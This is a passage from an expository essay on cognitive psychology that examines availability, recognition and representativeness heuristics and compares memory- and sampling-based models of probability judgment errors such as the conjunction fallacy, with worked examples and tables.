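Here A and d are positive constants. If d is 0.7, doubling the gap cuts the odds by about 38%, whether the gap grows from 1 day to 2 or from 30 days to 60. The odds fall quickly at first and then slowly. In laboratory experiments, forgetting follows much the same curve, and practice improves memory much as past use raised the odds. Anderson and Schooler concluded that people tend to remember most easily what they are most likely to need.

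This gives availability a sounder basis than Tversky and Kahneman's appeal to the strength of associations. People are also often good at remembering frequencies, and Sedlmeier and colleagues cite a large literature in which judgments of how often letters, words and other events occur closely follow the true order. But memory reflects what a person has encountered, so ease of recall is a valid cue to how common something is only when those encounters are a fair sample.

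### How knowing less can help

Recognition is an even simpler cue. Large cities appear in the news more than small ones, so a city that someone has heard of is probably larger than one they haven't. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer used the term "recognition heuristic" for the rule of choosing the recognized option. In 2002 they reported that 62% of students in Chicago correctly said that San Diego had more people than San Antonio, while all of the students they asked in Munich got it right. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio.

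A small calculation shows how ignorance could help. Ten cities make 45 pairs. Suppose that when someone recognizes only one city in a pair, it is the larger one 80% of the time. When they recognize both, they use what else they know, which is right 60% of the time. When they recognize neither, they guess.

| Cities recognized | Pairs with one recognized (80% right) | Pairs with both recognized (60% right) | Pairs with neither recognized (50% right) | Expected number right |
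| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 (50%) |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 31 (69%) |
| 10 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 27 (60%) |

The person who recognizes half of the cities beats the one who recognizes all of them, because the second person can never use recognition.

The effect depends on recognition being a better cue than the person's other knowledge. If we swap the 80% and 60%, the person who knows all ten cities gets 80% right and the one who knows five gets 62%. The table also assumes that other knowledge stays equally poor as people learn about more cities, which seems unlikely. If that knowledge is right 70% of the time for the person who recognizes all ten, the advantage of recognizing fewer cities disappears. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego in population, so the German students' answer would now be wrong, although San Diego might still be more famous.

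People also don't rely on recognition alone. In 2003 Daniel Oppenheimer found that American students judged invented foreign cities to be larger than nearby towns they recognized but knew were small. This is sensible, but it means that people use other knowledge even when they could answer by recognition alone. Thorsten Pachur and Guido Biele found that recognizing a team was a useful cue for laypeople forecasting the 2004 European soccer championship, but experts still made better forecasts.

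Fluency, or how quickly a name comes to mind, can help when people recognize both options. Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2008 that how quickly people recognize a name can indicate real quantities, such as a city's population, and that people can sense differences in this speed. Like recognition, fluency works only when the quantity is related to how often people encounter the name.

These results show that simple cues from memory can be accurate, but not that every use of them is justified. Stich uses two examples from animals to argue that evolution doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. Rats that become ill after tasting something new avoid that flavor afterward, even if radiation many hours later caused the illness. If most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with food, this habit produces mostly false "beliefs", yet natural selection could favor it because one poisoning is so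 harmful. A toad that has learned to avoid a harmful millipede will go on swallowing metal pellets until it can't jump, even though its feeding habits usually work well.

A heuristic can thus be useful without being accurate, or accurate in one setting and badly wrong in another. The fourth premise is too simple if it implies that a habit is irrational because it fails in some settings. But someone who keeps using the habit where it fails, and could know better, can be accused of irrationality.

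### Who makes the errors, and can they learn?

The charge of irrationality is fairer if people could do better. The psychologist Keith Stanovich tested the main defenses of human rationality by looking at who makes the errors. One defense is that the errors are random slips. If so, doing badly on one kind of problem shouldn't predict doing badly on another. According to a review by Hitchcock (2000), Stanovich and Richard West gave the same people four kinds of reasoning test and found modest correlations between all but one pair of tests. They concluded that not all of the errors were random. This doesn't completely rule out slips, because a careless person might make more of them on every test.

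*Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) also uses intelligence to help decide which standard is right. If abler people, who presumably understand a problem better, tend to give the textbook answer, that is some evidence that the answer is correct. On the Linda problem, 121 of 150 students broke the conjunction rule, and their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, averaged 82 points lower than those of the other 29. But students who gave the Bayesian answer to problems like the cab problem did not have higher scores, so this argument supports the conjunction rule better than the standard use of base rates. Even for the conjunction rule, the argument is not decisive, since abler students may just be better at guessing which answer the researchers expect.

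Intelligence offers limited protection against these errors. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports a correlation of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, so intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the differences in performance between people. In 2008 Stanovich and West reported that the conjunction effect was unrelated to cognitive ability when separate groups judged "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". More intelligent people seem to be better at noticing that a rule applies when they see both options, but they have much the same first impression as everyone else.

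Training can improve answers. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues telephoned students on a statistics course for a supposed survey about sports. One question was why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. The share who gave a statistical explanation, such as luck in the first year, rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end. This is encouraging because the students didn't know that the call was connected to their course, though most still gave no statistical explanation. Another study found that two years of graduate training in psychology greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while training in law or chemistry did not.

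The errors also depend on what people have been taught. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported in 2001 that teaching people to turn probabilities into counts worked better than teaching them Bayes' rule, and that the benefit lasted longer. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2015 that a single session with an educational computer game reduced several biases by more than 30% immediately, and by more than 20% at least two months later. One of their two experiments included errors of representativeness. However, the tests were questionnaires about the same biases that the game had covered.

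These studies suggest that training can reduce the errors, but they don't show that it removes the intuition behind them. The research psychologists who trusted small samples had all studied statistics. Training seems to help most when people recognize that a problem calls for what they have learned.

### Where the two sides agree

Samuels and colleagues argue that the "rationality wars" were mostly about exaggerations. Kahneman and Tversky sometimes wrote as if people had only heuristics to rely on, and Gigerenzer sometimes wrote as if the errors disappeared when the problems were worded better. When they were careful, both sides accepted that people make systematic errors on many problems and reason well on many others. Samuels and colleagues think Gigerenzer's work on training commits him to this view, because training can improve people's reasoning only if it was flawed before.

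That last step is hasty, because rewording a question can improve answers by clearing up a misunderstanding, even if people's reasoning was sound. Some of the Harvard group may have reasoned soundly about a question they misunderstood. But misunderstanding can't explain all of the benefit of natural frequencies, which also make the arithmetic easier, and Gigerenzer does not deny that people struggle with percentages.

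Samuels and colleagues identify three remaining disagreements: whether probability theory gives these problems a single right answer, whether it applies to single events, and whether the heuristics are too vague to explain anything. They leave out how often the errors occur in ordinary life. Both sides can agree that people make "many" errors and still disagree about whether these happen daily or mainly in the laboratory. To settle this, researchers would need a representative sample of the judgments people actually make, and neither side has collected one.

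*Rationality wars epistemological boundaries and the limits of reductionism* points out that the answer matters for policy, because definitions of rationality shape what governments do. If people's errors are common and hard to correct, governments have more reason to arrange choices so that a careless decision does little harm. If most errors come from statistics that are presented confusingly, presenting the numbers more clearly and teaching people how to use them may be enough.

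## Models that derive the errors from limited memory and computation

Nobody can recall every case that bears on a question. Someone who wants to know how often it snows in April may think of a few Aprils and answer from those. In several models, people estimate a probability sensibly, by counting relevant cases among those they remember or imagine, but still make certain errors because they can't consider every case. If real people make the same errors, those errors don't prove that they use the wrong method.

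To explain a bias, each model needs something besides a small sample that pushes the errors in one direction. Estimates based on three randomly chosen Aprils are often wrong, but their errors average out to zero. One candidate is the starting point of the search. *Noise in Cognition* points out that the starting point affects the result of a short search but not of a long one. A question about death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" starts people off with three diseases, and they may stop before they think of cancer. This could be why naming unusual examples lowers estimates.

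### Counting with mistakes

In *Surprisingly Rational*, the computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts imagine a memory full of past episodes, each with a mark that records whether event A happened. To estimate the probability of A, a person counts the marks and divides by the number of episodes. But with probability d, they misread a mark, taking a yes for a no or a no for a yes. If the true proportion is P, then:

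average estimate = (1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

If d is 0.1, people estimate a true probability of 5% as 14% on average, 50% as 50%, and 95% as 86%. The mistakes are random, but they raise estimates of rare events because people have many more chances to count a false case than to miss a true one.

The formula also explains why separate estimates can add up to more than 100%. If exactly one of n outcomes must happen, the average total is 1 + (n − 2) × d. With two outcomes this is 100%, close to the 99% from the medical students who judged whether a patient would survive. With four outcomes and d at 0.1, it is 120%. The physicians' total of 164% would require a d of 0.32, which means misreading almost one mark in three.

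The model fits causes of death less well. Strokes cause far fewer than half of all deaths, so noise should make people overestimate the number of stroke deaths, but people in Oregon estimated about a twentieth of the actual number.

Costello and Watts's main evidence comes from a rule that links four probabilities:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose the true values are 20%, 50%, 10% and 60%. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 26%, 50%, 18% and 58%. Three of the four are wrong, but 26 + 50 − 18 − 58 is still zero. The formula adds d to every estimate, and the rule adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the added d's cancel.

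In a test of this, 83 people estimated all four probabilities for 12 pairs of weather conditions in Ireland, such as cloudy and cold. The sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although 49% of the estimates for "A and B" broke the conjunction rule. Costello and Watts argue that heuristics can't explain the near-zero average, because people would need to know the rules of probability to make their errors cancel.

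Their second experiment, with 66 people, gave less consistent results. The same sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should have been zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts combine the two into an average of −0.01, which is close to zero only because the two deviations cancel. Each average is more than three standard errors from zero if one treats its 594 values as independent, though they came from only 66 people.

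In other sums, the noise doesn't fully cancel. For example, P(A and B) + P(A but not B) − P(A) should be zero, but it adds two estimates and subtracts one, so one d remains. Four sums of this kind averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two sums that leave two d's averaged 48.7 and 52.7. These averages fit the model well if d is about 0.25.

But a simple averaging rule predicts the same pattern. Suppose people answer "A and B" with a weighted average that gives 70% of the weight to the less likely event, and "A or B" with one that gives 70% to the more likely event. For events of 20% and 50%, the answers are 29% and 41%, which add up to 70%, just as 20% and 50% do, so the first sum is again zero. The sums that should leave one d all come to 38 points, and those that should leave two come to 76. So errors can cancel even when people don't follow probability theory. Costello and Watts (2016)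 acknowledge in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that a rival averaging model also predicts the zero.

Even with random error added, averaging predicts that people will break the conjunction rule at least half the time for nearly any combination, but for some combinations fewer than 10% of people do.

### Correcting a small sample

Someone who has eaten at a restaurant twice and enjoyed both meals shouldn't conclude that every meal there will be good. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people allow for this by adjusting what they recall toward a general prior belief. The adjustment works like adding β imaginary cases with the event and β without it to a sample of N real ones:

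estimate = (number of recalled cases with A + β) / (N + 2β)

With β at 1, two good meals out of two give an estimate of 75%. If an event has a true probability of 5% and people judge it from eight recalled cases, their average estimate is (0.4 + 1)/10, or 14%. The noise model gives the same average with d at 0.1. The two formulas have the same average when d = β/(N + 2β), although people misread their memories in the noise model, whereas here they read them correctly and then adjust their estimates.

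The models do make different predictions about conditional probabilities and about how much answers vary. In two new experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler better captured people's average judgments. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases people were assumed to recall.

If all true probabilities from 0% to 100% are equally common, adding one case to each side of a sample of eight cuts the average squared error by a fifth. But for an event with a true probability of 5%, the adjustment doubles the average squared error. A general-purpose correction can therefore improve estimates overall and still make people's judgments of rare events less accurate.

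### Imagining the worst more often

Drawing cases at random is a poor way to make some decisions. Suppose a shortcut saves a driver time worth 5 points but carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs 1,000. The expected loss from an accident is 10 points, which is more than the time saved is worth, so the driver should not take the shortcut. But if the driver imagines ten trips at random, there is a 90% chance that none includes an accident, and the shortcut will look good.

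Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, propose that people simulate extreme outcomes more often than they occur. One way to do this is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its value lies from the average. In this example, the driver would imagine an accident half the time. To avoid exaggerating the danger, each imagined accident must then count for less:

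weight = true probability / probability of imagining it = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02

If k of the ten imagined trips end in an accident, the estimated loss is k/10 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 2k points. The driver wrongly takes the shortcut only if k is 0, 1 or 2, which happens about 5% of the time. The driver now decides much better, but accidents come to mind far more often than they happen. Anyone who judges how common accidents are by how often they come to mind, without fully correcting for the difference, will overestimate their frequency.

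On this account, people cannot make good decisions quickly without some availability bias. In *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) illustrate the bias with the 38% of Americans who said the September 11 attacks had made them less likely to travel overseas.

To weight the accident correctly, the driver must already know roughly how likely it is, which is much of what imagining it was meant to reveal. Memory may help, since people tend to remember emotional events better. A bigger difficulty is that the bias may be weaker than the model assumes. Lieder and his co-authors cite the 1978 study of causes of death as evidence that people overestimate extreme events, but when Pachur combined that study's data with later data, he found little sign that people overestimate dramatic causes more than others.

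### Memories that get in each other's way

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, start from two regularities of recall. People tend to remember what resembles the question (similarity), and other memories that also resemble it get in the way (interference). In a simplified version, when people search their memory for a particular kind of case:

chance of recalling a matching case = total similarity of matching cases / total similarity of all cases

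Suppose someone remembers 100 deaths, 5 from floods and 95 from other causes. Each death has a similarity of 1 to its own kind and 0.1 to the other kind. A search for flood deaths succeeds 5/(5 + 9.5) = 34% of the time, and a search for other deaths succeeds 95/(95 + 0.5) = 99% of the time. If the person compares the two success rates, they will put the share of flood deaths at 34/(34 + 99), or about 26%, instead of 5%. Asking about floods helps flood deaths come to mind, but causes the question doesn't mention get no such help, which fits people's neglect of branches missing from a fault tree.

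Interference between memories can also produce representativeness. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2020) argue that a group is less likely to bring a trait to mind if the trait is also common in other groups. In their experiment, people saw two groups of images with different mixtures of colors. People recalled a color from one group more often when it was rarer in the other, although the first group had not changed. Interference could therefore explain why beliefs about a group depend on which group people compare it with.

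This is better evidence than a good fit to old results, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect. But the evidence comes from tests of memory for colored images, and the model's predictions for richer cases depend on similarities that researchers have to measure or assume.

### The Linda problem as a test

Noise can't explain why 85% of people rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" if it affects both estimates equally. It can reverse the order of two estimates, but the average for the combination is never higher than the average for "bank teller", so at most half of people should get the order wrong. Costello and Watts first replied that confusing questions had inflated the 85%. In 2016 they changed the model instead, assuming that people make more mistakes with combinations because they have to check two things.

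The Bayesian sampler needs a similar addition. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, explain that the model assumes smaller samples for combinations, which gives the prior more influence. The table shows both additions for true probabilities of 5% and 4%.

| Assumption | Average estimate for bank teller | Average estimate for feminist bank teller |
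| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal noise (d = 0.10) | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| More noise for the combination (d = 0.12) | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Eight recalled cases for each | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Only six cases for the combination | 14.0% | 15.5% |

Some independent evidence supports extra noise. Costello and Watts reanalyzed two experiments in which people saw sets of colored shapes and estimated proportions that the researchers knew. Estimates for combinations, such as red squares, were typically off by 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for single features. But when a combination made up 40% of the set, people estimated about 50%, whereas the fitted model predicts only 42%.

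The revised model also reproduced how error rates vary across ten scenarios from a 1996 study by Fisk and Pidgeon. Observed and simulated rates correlated at 0.95, although the researchers chose the true probability of each combination to suit the data, which makes a good fit easier to get. For the scenario with the highest observed error rate, 84%, the model gave 66%. The model was less accurate about the size of the error. For the same scenario, people's average estimates were 84% and 21% for the two parts and 42% for the combination, but the model's estimate for the combination was 22%. In all ten combinations of a likely and an unlikely part, people's average estimate for the combination was 4 to 21 percentage points above their estimate for the unlikely part, while the model's was never more than about one point above.

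The noise model also predicts more errors when the added detail is more probable, but Tentori and colleagues found that errors depend more on whether the evidence supports the detail than on how probable it is. In *Noisy probability, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) likewise argued that recent experiments contradict the noise model's account of the fallacy.

Utility-weighted sampling doesn't explain the Linda problem unless being a feminist bank teller is an extreme outcome. The memory model may explain it, and an earlier draft of *Memory and Probability* lists the conjunction fallacy among the effects it covers. This explanation requires that people search memory separately for each description, and that "feminist" helps the search more than it hurts. The second assumption may fail, because the many feminists who are not bank tellers also resemble the longer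 description and could interfere.

### A comparison with 78 judgments per person

The Linda problem alone is a weak test of a model, because the model only has to get one ordering right. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, tested models on a much wider set of answers. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, 1,162 Americans each gave 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states or combinations of states. In 59% of cases, people judged a combination more likely than at least one of its parts, and in 37%, more likely than both.

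Estimates for opposite outcomes usually added up to more than 100%. This conflicts with the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, which both predict an average of exactly 100%, and with the earlier results for two outcomes.

Huang and colleagues proposed a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of two questions can matter. People may find it easier to think of Linda as a bank teller if they first think of her as a feminist. The model then describes how people move gradually toward a number on the answer scale, possibly tending to go too high or too low. The table gives each model's average score on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better.

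| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Random answers | 718.4 |
| Bayesian sampler | 662.9 |
| New model with ordinary probability | 618.3 |
| New model with quantum probability | 616.5 |

The new model keeps nearly all of its improvement over the Bayesian sampler when it uses ordinary instead of quantum probability, so most of the improvement comes from a better description of how people turn a belief into a number. When the researchers fitted the models without the combinations and then used them to predict the combinations, the new model did much better, except on "A or B" questions, where the Bayesian sampler did slightly better.

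The choice of questions also matters. Huang and colleagues used pilot studies to find election questions that were likely to produce fallacies. On the weather questions from the 2020 study by Zhu and colleagues, the two models nearly tied, at 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler and 1,610 for the quantum model. Huang and colleagues left the noise model out of their main comparison because it treats some possible answers as impossible. Huang and Busemeyer later included it in a three-way test and again favored the quantum model, while noting some limitations. Imannezhad and colleagues call the quantum model the best joint explanation available, but one of them, Pothos, helped to develop it. None of these comparisons tested utility-weighted sampling or the memory model.

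### Do limited resources make the errors rational?

Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation. By this standard, people should stop recalling cases when another one would cost more than it is worth. For an event with a true probability of 50%, someone who answers with the proportion in a sample of N cases should minimize:

expected squared error + cost of recall = 0.25/N + c × N

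If recalling each case carries a penalty c, measured in the same units as the error, the best sample size is 0.5/√c, which is 5 cases if c is 0.01 and 50 if c is 0.0001.

Whether someone recalls 5 cases or 50, some value of c makes that number optimal in the same calculation, so a researcher who chooses c after seeing the behavior can never find a mistake by this standard. Bowers and Davis, quoted in *Surprisingly Rational*, similarly complained that researchers can adjust the priors and likelihoods in Bayesian models to fit "almost any pattern of results".

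Defenders can reply that researchers can estimate c in one task and use it to predict behavior in another. Researchers can also predict that people will search longer and make smaller errors when accuracy matters more or they have plenty of time. The evidence for this second prediction is mixed. Paying people didn't reduce the error about letters, and giving them more time didn't change their estimates of how many words a category had. Fewer people made the Linda error when they had to bet, but the betting question also left out the word "probable". These experiments are weak tests because none of them measured the time and effort that recall took.

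The models also differ in how far they justify the errors. If people misread their memories at random, their method may be sound, but the misreading does them no good. The Bayesian sampler offers a stronger justification, because its adjustment can improve accuracy even as it makes people's answers inconsistent. Lieder and his co-authors go further, treating the bias as a by-product of the best available way to decide. The memory model mainly describes how recall works, and recall could work that way without being optimal.

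Limited memory and computation are a good explanation for the conjunction error when people judge only one description, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, but a poor one when "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" are side by side. To break the conjunction rule by sampling, people have to recall a new set of cases for each description or judge the same cases inconsistently. Huang and colleagues object to the noise model on the grounds that a second sample is wasteful. Using one set of cases for both descriptions would take less effort. It would also never produce the error if people classified each case only once, since every feminist bank teller they recalled would also count as a bank teller.

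People may not notice that one description includes the other, and noticing also takes effort. But most students who saw Tversky and Kahneman's argument for the correct answer still preferred the argument from resemblance.
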